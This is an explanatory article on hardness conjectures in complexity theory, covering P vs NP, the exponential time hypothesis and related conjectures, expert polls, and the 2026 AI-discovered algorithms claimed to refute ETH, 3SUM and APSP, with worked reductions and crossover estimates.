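Specialists disagree about how soon a proof might come. Varun Kanade of Oxford University thinks the new results could bring researchers closer to a proof, but that it will probably need new approaches, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine", because the new technique can't handle the full power of ordinary computation. Yet Root.cz reported that Aaronson, reacting to the run of discoveries that November, felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

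## Which problems are believed intractable, and on what evidence?

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, so researchers assume it and work out what follows. That assumption is often too weak. A cryptographer needs problems that are hard on almost every random instance, and a programmer with a large road network may want to know whether an algorithm that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps could be replaced by one that takes n<sup>2</sup>. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether such problems or such an algorithm exist. Complexity theorists have therefore proposed other hardness conjectures, which are precise but unproven claims that no algorithm solves a given problem within a given time.

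| Conjecture | Claim | If it is false | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm | Every problem in NP has one | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Some function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs | Most cryptography is insecure in principle | Unproven; a proof would also settle P versus NP |
| Factoring is hard | No ordinary computer can factor large random numbers in polynomial time | RSA encryption is insecure in principle | Unproven; no public practical attack on RSA by 28 November |
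| Learning with errors is hard | No fast algorithm recovers a secret list of numbers from many linear equations with small random errors | Leading replacements for RSA lose their basis | Unproven |
| Exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some c > 0 | Lower bounds in hundreds of papers lose their basis | Two claimed refutations on 26 October, under independent review |
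| Strong ETH | As conditions get longer, the time for satisfiability approaches 2<sup>n</sup> | Many proofs that known polynomial-time algorithms are nearly the best possible lose their basis | False if ETH is false |
| 3SUM | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps | Lower bounds for many geometry problems lose their basis | Unproven; the next section covers challenges to it |
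| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest distance between every two of n points takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps | Several other network problems also have much faster algorithms | Unproven; the next section covers challenges to it |
| Unique games | Certain puzzles with two-variable conditions are NP-hard even to solve approximately | Many proofs that approximation algorithms can't improve lose their basis | Unproven |
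| Quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently | No quantum algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time | A quantum computer could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time | Unproven; a proof would also settle P versus NP |

According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's claimed algorithm takes subexponential time for conditions of any fixed length, so it would refute strong ETH directly. Rumours of a fast factoring method circulated in late November, but Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA.

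On 6 November a company called Physical Superintelligence claimed to have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that quantum computers gain exponential speed only on problems with a suitable structure. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) explains that speed here means how many times a program reads its input. Even if the proof is correct, a quantum computer might still solve 3-SAT quickly by exploiting the structure of the formula.

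### Which conjectures imply which

In this list, an arrow means that if the statement on the left is true, so is the one on the right:

- Strong ETH → ETH → P ≠ NP
- Factoring is hard → one-way functions exist → P ≠ NP
- Learning with errors is hard → one-way functions exist → P ≠ NP
- Quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently → P ≠ NP

If factoring is hard, then multiplying two large random primes is a one-way function, because it is easy to do but undoing it requires factoring the product. The existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP. An input that produces a given output is a certificate that you can check by computing the function, so if P equalled NP, a fast program could find such an input for any function that is easy to compute.

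Nobody has proved that any of these arrows can be reversed, so a conjecture on the left could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. For example, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would disprove both ETH and strong ETH, because 2<sup>√n</sup> grows more slowly than 2<sup>cn</sup> for every positive c. But its running time still wouldn't be polynomial. It would take 2<sup>100</sup> steps with 10,000 variables, which is about n<sup>7.5</sup>, and 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps with a million variables, which is about n<sup>50</sup>, and the exponent of n would keep rising.

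Factoring could also turn out to be easy without making 3-SAT easy, since hardly anyone expects factoring to be NP-complete. Aaronson wrote in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* that factoring is probably hard for ordinary computers, but that if it isn't, "we're still living on Earth". He did not think the same would be true if NP-complete problems were easy.

The 3SUM and shortest-paths conjectures concern problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms, so refuting them would not disprove P ≠ NP. The unique games conjecture is that certain puzzles are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for them would give one for every problem in NP. Even if the conjecture is true, the puzzles are intractable only if P ≠ NP.

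### A reduction from 3-SAT to independent set

Thousands of problems are intractable if P ≠ NP, because reductions connect them. One is the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points with no link between any two of them. If the points are jobs and the links mark clashes, the problem is to decide whether k of the jobs can go ahead together.

The four-condition formula from the first section was:

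(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

We can turn it into a network as follows:

1. Draw a point for each part of each condition, which makes 12 points.
2. Link the three points of each condition to one another, which makes four triangles with 12 links.
3. Link each point to every point that contradicts it, such as a to "not a". This adds nine links.
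4. Set k to the number of conditions, which is four.

An independent set can contain only one point from each triangle, so a set of four must take one from every condition, and it can't contain both a and "not a". As with the clique network, such a set exists exactly when the formula has a solution. One such set is b, "not c", a and "not d", taken from the conditions in order. It makes a and b true and c and d false.

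The network also gives the right answer for a formula with no solution. Adding the conditions "not a", "not c" and "not d" adds three points and four links, and raises k to seven. An independent set of seven points must include the three new ones. It can take only b from the first condition, because the new points rule out a and c. All three points of the third condition are then linked to points already in the set. The largest independent set has six points, so the answer is no.

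A 3-SAT formula with m conditions gives a network of 3m points. An algorithm that solved independent set in N<sup>3</sup> steps on N points could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT in 27m<sup>3</sup> steps, plus the short time needed to build the network.

We can convert the independent-set problem into others. In the network for the four-condition formula, removing all 21 links and joining the 45 pairs that had none gives the clique network from the first section. The eight points outside the independent set touch every link, because no link joins two points inside the set. Finding four independent points is therefore the same as finding eight points that touch every link, which is like placing guards at junctions so that they can watch every corridor. Cook's theorem shows that all of these problems can be converted back to 3-SAT, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none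 does.

### Failed searches for an algorithm

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled other researchers three times about P and NP. In the first report, *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), Richard Karp could argue for P ≠ NP only by pointing out that everyone who had tried to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem had failed.

That argument rests on a great deal of searching, including by people who may never have heard of P versus NP. If an engineer is looking for a faster way to draw up timetables and the timetabling problem is NP-complete, finding a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP.

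Researchers have proved that some failed approaches to hard problems could not have worked. In 1987 E. R. Swart claimed to have reduced the travelling salesman problem, a routing problem, to a linear program of polynomial size. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so this would have proved that P = NP. In response, Mihalis Yannakakis proved that any symmetric linear program of this type must be enormous, and in 2012 Samuel Fiorini and colleagues removed the symmetry condition. These theorems show that more ingenuity would not have saved the approach, though they rule out only one family of algorithms.

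It is hard to know how much failed searching for a fast algorithm is enough to suggest that none exists. In *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019), Gasarch wondered whether 50 years is a long or short time in mathematics. The Graph Minor Theorem, a very difficult result about networks, had unexpectedly produced polynomial-time algorithms for some problems, and he could imagine another such theorem doing the same for 3-SAT.

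Practical programs for satisfiability, called SAT solvers, can handle some formulas with millions of variables but can fail on much smaller ones. Gasarch offered a prize for colouring a 17 × 17 grid with four colours so that no rectangle has four corners of the same colour. The puzzle can be written as a formula with only 1,156 variables, yet standard solvers couldn't solve it, and finding a solution took a much more sophisticated one. The solvers' success on large formulas is consistent with P ≠ NP, which requires only that every fast program fail on some instances.

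### Other classes that would collapse

If P equalled NP, many other classes would equal P too. To solve a problem in NP, we must decide whether some x passes a quick check. In a harder type of problem, we must decide whether some x passes a quick check against every possible y, such as whether some opening move beats every reply. To confirm that a given x works, we need to know whether any y defeats it, which is itself an NP problem. If P equalled NP, a fast program could solve it, so the harder problem would be in NP and therefore in P. The same argument works for any fixed number of moves, so every class in this series, which complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, would equal P.

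Most researchers think that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. In the 2019 poll, published as Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), 88 of the 103 people who answered this question agreed. But their belief adds little independent support for P ≠ NP. Thousands of people have looked for fast algorithms for 3-SAT and the thousands of problems equivalent to it, without finding any. When Gasarch looked for similar evidence about the 42nd level of the hierarchy, he realised nobody had a list of natural problems to try at that level, and his confidence fell.

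Aaronson makes a more general argument. P and EXP are known to differ, so anyone who believes that P equals NP must believe that NP differs from EXP. If those two classes differ, he asks, why not P and NP? The argument shows that it would be odd to expect classes to be equal in general, but it gives no reason to think that the proven gap lies between P and NP rather than between NP and EXP. In Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012), Lane Hemaspaandra, the column's editor, recalled that most theorists had once expected certain other pairs of classes to differ, until proofs showed that they were equal.

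### Where algorithms and hardness proofs meet

Aaronson also points out that fast algorithms often stop working at exactly the threshold where hardness proofs begin to apply. For example, a fast algorithm decides satisfiability when every condition has at most two parts, but the problem is NP-complete when conditions can have three.

The match can be much closer than this. Suppose we want to satisfy as many conditions as possible, where each condition involves three different variables and fails for only one of their eight settings. Random values then satisfy seven-eighths (87.5%) of the conditions on average. In 1974 David Johnson gave a fast algorithm that always does at least this well. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. A fast algorithm that always satisfied at least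 88% of the conditions in such cases would prove that P = NP.

Suppose we want to cover n items with as few sets as possible from a given list. If we repeatedly choose the set that covers the most remaining items, we use at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets, or roughly nine times the minimum for 10,000 items. Guaranteeing a noticeably smaller multiple is NP-hard.

If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could cross one of these thresholds into the NP-hard region. Many people have tried to improve approximation algorithms without any interest in P versus NP, some of them before anyone had proved where that region began. Any of them could have crossed into it by accident, but as far as anyone knows, none has.

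This is better evidence than Karp's list of failures, but it has a similar weakness. If 3-SAT had a fast algorithm of a kind nobody has imagined, familiar algorithms would still stop at 87.5%, and Håstad's proof would still be correct. The matching thresholds make it less likely that we have overlooked an ordinary algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence against one of an unimagined kind.

### Whether the failures are independent

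In the comments under Aaronson's responses, a reader called Anup asked whether failed searches for an algorithm are evidence that none exists. Nobody would draw that conclusion if third-graders had searched and failed, he wrote, so why should we draw it when adults fail? He compared the belief in P ≠ NP to a tenth-century belief that humans would never fly.

Aaronson replied that people in the tenth century could see birds, bats and insects flying, whereas nobody has seen a physical system solve NP-complete problems efficiently. He thought faster-than-light travel was a better comparison, because P ≠ NP, if true, explains so much else. His reply addresses the analogy with flight, but it doesn't address the worry that researchers who have read the same textbooks may all miss the same idea.

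An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the odds that a fast algorithm exists are even, and 20 research groups look for it. If it exists, each group has an independent 20% chance of finding it. The chance that all 20 miss it is about 1.2%, so their failure cuts the probability that it exists from 50% to about 1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the algorithm, if it exists, depends on an idea that none of the groups could have had. After the same 20 failures, the probability that it exists is still about 24%. A million more failures by groups with the same training would lower it only to 23%.

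People with different training have searched for fast algorithms, including number theorists, chip designers and people who would have made a lot of money from finding one. But Gasarch thought complexity theorists might have fallen into "group think". He wrote that the field rewards the next conference paper and that its members may spend too much time proving that existing techniques can't work. He also recalled that outsiders laid the groundwork for solving Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for an algorithm to decide whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. No such algorithm exists, a possibility Hilbert had probably never considered.

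The claims about ETH are a more direct test. In the 2012 poll, the cryptographer Boaz Barak wrote that satisfiability "almost certainly requires exponential time to solve". If the October claims stand, he was wrong, and specialists missed a much faster algorithm for decades. That algorithm would not run in polynomial time, but the fact that they missed it would make it harder to argue that they could not have missed one that does.

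### Gasarch's polls

The share of respondents who believed that P differs from NP rose in each of Gasarch's polls:

| Poll | Respondents | How they answered | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | By email and through theory newsgroups | 61 (61%) | 9 | 30 |
| 2012 | 152 | By email, after requests by email and on a blog | 126 (83%) | 12 | 14 |
| 2019 | 124 | On an online SurveyMonkey form | 109 (88%) | 15 | 0 |

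The poll respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. For the 2002 poll, Gasarch wrote to theorists whose email addresses he happened to have, posted to newsgroups and asked the staff of a theory newsletter.

Most of the rise in support for P ≠ NP comes from the disappearance of respondents who took neither side. Among those who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In the earlier polls people could write any answer, and 22 of the 100 respondents in 2002 gave no opinion. The 2019 form offered yes or no, and Gasarch suspected that people felt obliged to tick one. The polls therefore don't show that the evidence for P ≠ NP became stronger.

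Experts gave similar answers. In 2012 Gasarch picked out 21 respondents who had won major prizes or belonged to the US national academies of science or engineering. Of these, 17 thought P differs from NP, two thought P equals NP and two didn't know. In 2019 he reported that 99% of respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem believed P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. He didn't say how many experts there were, but his other percentages fit a group of about 13, in which case none can have disagreed.

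To gauge how firmly people held this belief, Gasarch also asked those who thought that P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 would still guess P ≠ NP. Gasarch himself would guess P = NP because, as he had explained in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (2011), he was more convinced that P ≠ NP would be hard to prove than that it was true.

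Respondents were less sure about the stronger conjectures. Only 65% of those who answered the question in 2019 thought factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the experts were no more confident. Gasarch hadn't asked about ETH. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist at the University of Washington, suggested adding it to the next poll because so many results had come to depend on strong ETH, and because he found it plausible that P ≠ NP was true and strong ETH false.

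### The dissenters

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, suspects that P equals NP but that nobody will ever know the algorithm. His model is the Graph Minor Theorem, which implies that certain fast algorithms exist without providing them. If we can draw a network on paper without any links crossing, for example, we can still do so after deleting a link or shrinking one until its two ends merge. The theorem states that any family of networks whose members stay in the family after such changes has a finite list of forbidden patterns. A program can check for each pattern in polynomial time, so a fast test for membership in the family always exists. Mathematicians know the two forbidden patterns for networks drawn without crossings, but nobody knows the list for most other families.

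Knuth thinks that 3-SAT could be similar. In a footnote in his book, which a reader quoted under Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*, he adds that almost all polynomial-time algorithms are too complicated for humans to understand. If so, we should expect fifty years of searches to have failed whether or not P equals NP. But his argument shows only that an unknown algorithm is possible, not that one is likely.

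If P equals NP, an algorithm that Leonid Levin described in the 1970s already finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. It runs every possible program in turn, giving each one more and more steps, and stops when one of them outputs a solution that satisfies the formula. If a fast program exists, the search eventually reaches it, and running the other programs slows it down by only a polynomial factor. In practice that factor would be so large that the search would be useless, and we might never learn the exponent. So even if Knuth is right that P equals NP, these problems could remain as hard to solve in practice as they are now.

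Richard Lipton, another computer scientist whom Gasarch lists among the serious people who think that P equals NP, has stressed that the algorithm might take n<sup>100</sup> steps or more. In that case, nobody would have found it by looking for practical methods. He and Kenneth Regan call such algorithms "galactic" because nobody on Earth would ever run them. Aaronson argues that even an algorithm with n<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps would change the world, because the only remaining obstacle to a practical one would be an arbitrary-looking exponent.

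Ryan Williams of MIT, who proved the 2010 lower bound that gets past all three barriers, thinks that P probably differs from NP but is less certain than most of his colleagues. In a 2018 essay, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, he put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 80%, of ETH at 70% and of strong ETH at 25%. Strong ETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, so his estimates give ETH a probability of about 88% if P ≠ NP, and strong ETH a probability of about 36% if ETH is true.

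Before the October claims, Aaronson put the chance that P equals NP at 3%, against Williams's 20%, though both had seen the same failed searches and matching thresholds. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their results on ETH, Williams felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, while Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, was surprised.

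## What happened to the exponential time hypothesis and its relatives?

If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, but an algorithm that takes n<sup>log n</sup> steps, with the logarithm to base 2, could still exist. For 100 variables, that is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps, which a fast processor could do in a few hours, whereas trying every assignment would mean checking about 10<sup>30</sup> of them. We can therefore infer little from P ≠ NP about whether formulas of a given size are out of reach.

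Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999 to specify how hard 3-SAT is. They pointed out in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013) that all NP-complete problems are equivalent with respect to polynomial-time solvability, but the time they need differs widely.

### The hypotheses

Researchers had spent decades lowering the base of the exponential for 3-SAT. Kovacs-Deak (2021) lists an algorithm that takes about 1.3303<sup>n</sup> steps and a randomised one that takes 1.308<sup>n</sup>. Later refinements reduced the randomised bound to about 1.307<sup>n</sup>, or 2<sup>0.386n</sup>. Under ETH, the base could fall further, but not below some constant greater than 1.

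Strong ETH concerns conditions with up to k parts instead of three. Let s<sub>k</sub> be the smallest s for which algorithms can solve such formulas with n variables in time approaching 2<sup>sn</sup>, so that s<sub>3</sub> is at most 0.386. ETH is the claim that s<sub>3</sub> is above zero, and Strong ETH is the claim that s<sub>k</sub> gets arbitrarily close to 1 as k grows. If Strong ETH is true, then for any base c below 2, such as 1.99, there is some k for which no algorithm can solve every such formula in c<sup>n</sup> time.

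The other two hypotheses concern problems that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. For 3SUM, a program can sort the n numbers and then, for each one, scan the list from both ends for two others that bring the total to zero, which takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. For all-pairs shortest paths, it can check, for each of the n points, whether going through that point shortens the route between each of the n<sup>2</sup> pairs, which takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. The hypotheses are that no algorithm lowers the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount. They allow smaller speedups, and researchers had found several.

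### A worked conditional lower bound

Suppose we have two lists, each with N strings of zeros and ones. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether some string from one list and some string from the other never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N<sup>2</sup> steps, multiplied by the length of the strings. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that if strong ETH is true, no algorithm can do much better.

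His reduction splits the variables of a formula into two halves. The four-condition formula from the first section was:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

We can put a and b in one half, and c and d in the other. Each setting of a half becomes a string with one digit per condition. The digit is 0 if the setting satisfies that condition, and 1 if the other half has to satisfy it.

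| a, b | String | c, d | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0001 | true, true | 0101 |
| true, false | 0101 | true, false | 0110 |
| false, true | 0010 | false, true | 1000 |
| false, false | 1000 | false, false | 1010 |

Making a and b true gives 0001, and making c and d false gives 1010. These strings have no 1 in the same position, so every condition holds. Nine of the 16 pairs have this property, which matches the nine solutions we found by checking every assignment.

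With n variables, each list has 2<sup>n/2</sup> strings. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N<sup>1.9</sup> steps would therefore decide satisfiability in about 2<sup>0.95n</sup> steps, however long the conditions are, which strong ETH rules out. Further reductions extend the bound to practical problems. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that if strong ETH is true, it takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps to compute the edit distance between two texts of n letters, which is the fewest changes that turn one into the other.

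### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were refuted before ETH. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published on 5 October 2026, gives algorithms that take about n<sup>1.9992</sup> steps for 3SUM and n<sup>2.9995</sup> for shortest paths when the numbers are whole and not too large. Anthropic's Claude model discovered the key algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it.

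That algorithm compares N sets with another N sets, all drawn from a small pool of D items. For each of N<sup>2</sup>/√D chosen pairs, we want to know how many items the two sets share. Checking one pair takes D steps, so checking them all separately takes N<sup>2</sup>√D. We can also write the sets as two matrices of zeros and ones and multiply them. Fast matrix multiplication counts the shared items for every possible pair in about N<sup>2</sup> steps, but we don't need most of those counts.

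The unwanted entries are hard to skip because, in most fast methods, each operation contributes to many entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried with several known methods and failed. Claude's algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. In Coppersmith's algorithm, enough operations contribute only to unwanted entries that omitting them cuts the time to about N<sup>2</sup>/D<sup>0.063</sup>, provided that D is at most N<sup>1/18</sup>.

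To show that comparing sets is hard, complexity theorists had already reduced both 3SUM and shortest paths to problems of this type. Now that there is a fast algorithm for comparing sets, the same reductions give faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many related problems, including tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules.

The savings are tiny. The figures here take all the constants in the running times as 1. The new algorithm for 3SUM is faster than n<sup>2</sup> by a factor of n<sup>0.0008</sup>, which saves 1.6% of the steps for a billion numbers. To save half of them, n would have to be 2<sup>1,250</sup>, or about 10<sup>376</sup>. For shortest paths between a billion points, the saving is 1.0%. An older algorithm by Ryan Williams is already faster than n<sup>3</sup> by a factor of roughly 2<sup>√log n</sup>, which is about 44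 for a billion points. The new shortest-paths algorithm doesn't overtake it until n reaches 2<sup>4,000,000</sup>.

There is good evidence that the algorithms are correct. Two specialists understand them well enough to have written the paper and take responsibility for it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean. Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that Anthropic offered the two specialists compensation for writing up the discovery, so they are not disinterested. But *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 17 November 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM that also beats n<sup>2</sup> by a fixed power, and extends it to finding any fixed odd number of values that add up to zero. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to share a mistake. For shortest paths, Chan and colleagues still rely on the original matrix method.

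The unique games conjecture, another from the previous section, may turn out to be true. On 6 October OpenAI released a claimed proof, with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. According to Aaronson, she was lecturing on it within weeks, under a title that ended "Proved (!!?)".

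### How the 3-SAT algorithms work

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that would refute ETH, and Anthropic announced another a few hours later. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies dated their proofs to 16 October, a coincidence that shocked Impagliazzo. Both algorithms count the assignments that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of each as 2 to the power Cn log log n/√log n, for some constant C. If the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears. Either way, s<sub>3</sub> would be zero, so ETH would be false.

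*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains OpenAI's main method. If a formula's 100 variables split into two groups of 50 and no condition involves both groups, we can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the counts, which means trying 2<sup>51</sup> settings instead of 2<sup>100</sup>. Hard formulas don't split like this. OpenAI's method adds a number T to the conditions in such a way that the formula is the original one when T = 0 but splits at certain other values of T.

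For example, the conditions "a or b" and "b or c" share the variable b, and five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, we can replace b in the second condition with (1 − T)b + Tc. When T = 1, the second condition becomes "c or c", so the formula splits into two parts that share no variables. Three settings of a and b satisfy the first condition and one setting of c satisfies the second, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T, we can turn the conditions into polynomials, as in the work on algebrisation, and the total over all eight assignments is 5 − 2T. Knowing only that this line has value 3 and slope −2 at T = 1, we could follow it back to T = 0 and recover the correct count, 5.

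In a large formula the line becomes a curve of higher degree, so the algorithm needs its height at several values of T, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These rates take a lot of computation because they again involve variables from different groups. The groups also can't be separated completely, so the algorithm lets conditions outside a group depend on a few totals, such as how many of the group's variables are true, and tries every combination of totals. Most of OpenAI's proof is about balancing these amounts of computation so that none of them comes close to 2<sup>n</sup>. Its best bound comes from a second method, in an appendix, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

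Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables. According to Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, it converts a formula into K tables, with every two tables sharing a string of bits. It must then add up the products of the table entries over all possible strings. To do this, it rewrites the requirement that two tables agree on their shared string as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, each of which takes little computation in its own order. It then merges the tables into groups and applies the same method to the groups.

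Each round of this squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent by a constant, which in the best version is 1/√2. Suppose, to simplify, that the exponent is 1 for two tables. Then it changes as follows:

| Rounds | Tables (K) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.25 |

The exponent is always 1/√log K, with the logarithm to base 2. This produces the √log n in the running time. Progress is so slow because halving the exponent requires raising K to the fourth power.

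### How large a formula has to be

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Aaronson summarised the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). If the logarithm is natural and there are no other constants, this is faster than 1.307<sup>n</sup> only above about 1.1 million variables. At that size both algorithms need about 10<sup>133,000</sup> steps, so neither is practical.

Even this figure depends heavily on details missing from the summary. In the table below, the first three rows compare simplified formulas with 1.307<sup>n</sup>. The last two are Majdoddin's estimates for general 3-SAT, which use the constants in Anthropic's proof.

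| Running time | Faster than older algorithms above |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>n/√ln n</sup> | about 800 variables |
| e<sup>n/√ln n</sup> | 1.1 million variables |
| e<sup>n ln ln n/√ln n</sup> | about 10<sup>242</sup> variables |
| Anthropic's proven bound | about 2<sup>2,200,000,000,000</sup> variables |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables |

Dias and Lima did a similar calculation for the method in OpenAI's appendix. For formulas with a few conditions per variable, they found that the proof doesn't guarantee the method is faster than trying every assignment until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, which would make the formula too large for anyone to write down.

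Better constants would not make Anthropic's method practical. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm in a broad class that includes it can give a speedup on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. He developed his proofs with Claude's help, and a few days after the announcement, others had had little time to check them. But Tulsyan independently calculated the same crossover size for one type of formula, and all the published estimates are far larger than any formula that could exist. A fast practical algorithm for 3-SAT, if someone finds one, will have to work differently.

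### What Lean and the reviewers have checked

According to Enter.co, OpenAI verified its proof in Lean the day after its model found it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the version Lean checked has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but still refutes ETH. Anthropic also published a Lean version. For both proofs, people still have to compare the formal statement with the paper.

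Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who are organising the independent review, wrote that nobody should take their participation as a guarantee of correctness, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. The arrangement was controversial because OpenAI had chosen the reviewers in advance. A panel of mathematical advisers had recommended against this practice a day earlier because it gives some researchers access before others.

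On 7 November ShiftDelete.Net's *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the outcome as pending, and on 3 December Eurasia Review still described the algorithms as claims. Many specialists are not waiting for a verdict. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false, and other groups have published work that builds on the new algorithms. It would be surprising if two companies had both made a fatal mistake that Lean's checks did not catch. But Dias and Lima, who worked through part of OpenAI's proof in detail to extract its constants, say they did not assess whether the proof is correct.

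### What happens to the conditional results

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers rely on ETH, according to GeekWeek. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The theorems in these papers have the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least this long". If ETH is false, the theorems remain correct but no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions.

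If ETH were false, some of the conclusions drawn from it would be false as well. The previous section turned a 3-SAT formula with m conditions into an independent set problem with 3m points. A theorem from 2001 lets us assume m is at most a fixed multiple of n, so if ETH is true, independent set on N points takes at least 2<sup>cN</sup> steps for some positive c. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set among the problems that would have a subexponential algorithm if 3-SAT had one.

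Other problems don't inherit a faster algorithm, at least not in any known way. The hardness proofs translate 3-SAT into the other problem, but using a fast 3-SAT algorithm requires a translation in the opposite direction. NP-completeness guarantees that such a translation exists, but the resulting formula may be too large. For example, many network problems ask for a set of points that are all connected to one another through the set. The natural way to express this as a formula takes about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in the new running time makes the exponent larger than n, so the advantage disappears.

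Researchers can sometimes find a smaller translation into 3-SAT. In cluster editing, the task is to add or delete at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. For more than a decade, the fastest known algorithm took about 1.62<sup>k</sup> steps, apart from a polynomial term. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that a subexponential algorithm exists, but others showed that this was impossible if ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes a translation small enough to give a subexponential algorithm, assuming the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct.

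The lower bound for orthogonal vectors loses the support of strong ETH, but it has other support. The reduction in the worked example works for conditions of any length, so the bound also follows from the conjecture that satisfiability with conditions of unlimited length takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of conditions. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms don't refute this conjecture, because they apply only when the length is fixed. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) had also shown that a much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would lead to surprisingly fast algorithms for two other problems for which nobody has improved even slightly on exhaustive search. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's new technique doesn't speed up orthogonal vectors.

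Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under its version for 3-SAT, no algorithm solves the problem in 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because they reduce the exponent only by a factor of about √log n, which grows more slowly than any power of n. Most of the old lower bounds survive in slightly weaker form. For example, ETH implied that the exponent for finding a round trip through a network drawn without crossings must grow at least as fast as √n, and the 1990 conjecture still rules out an exponent of n<sup>0.49</sup>.

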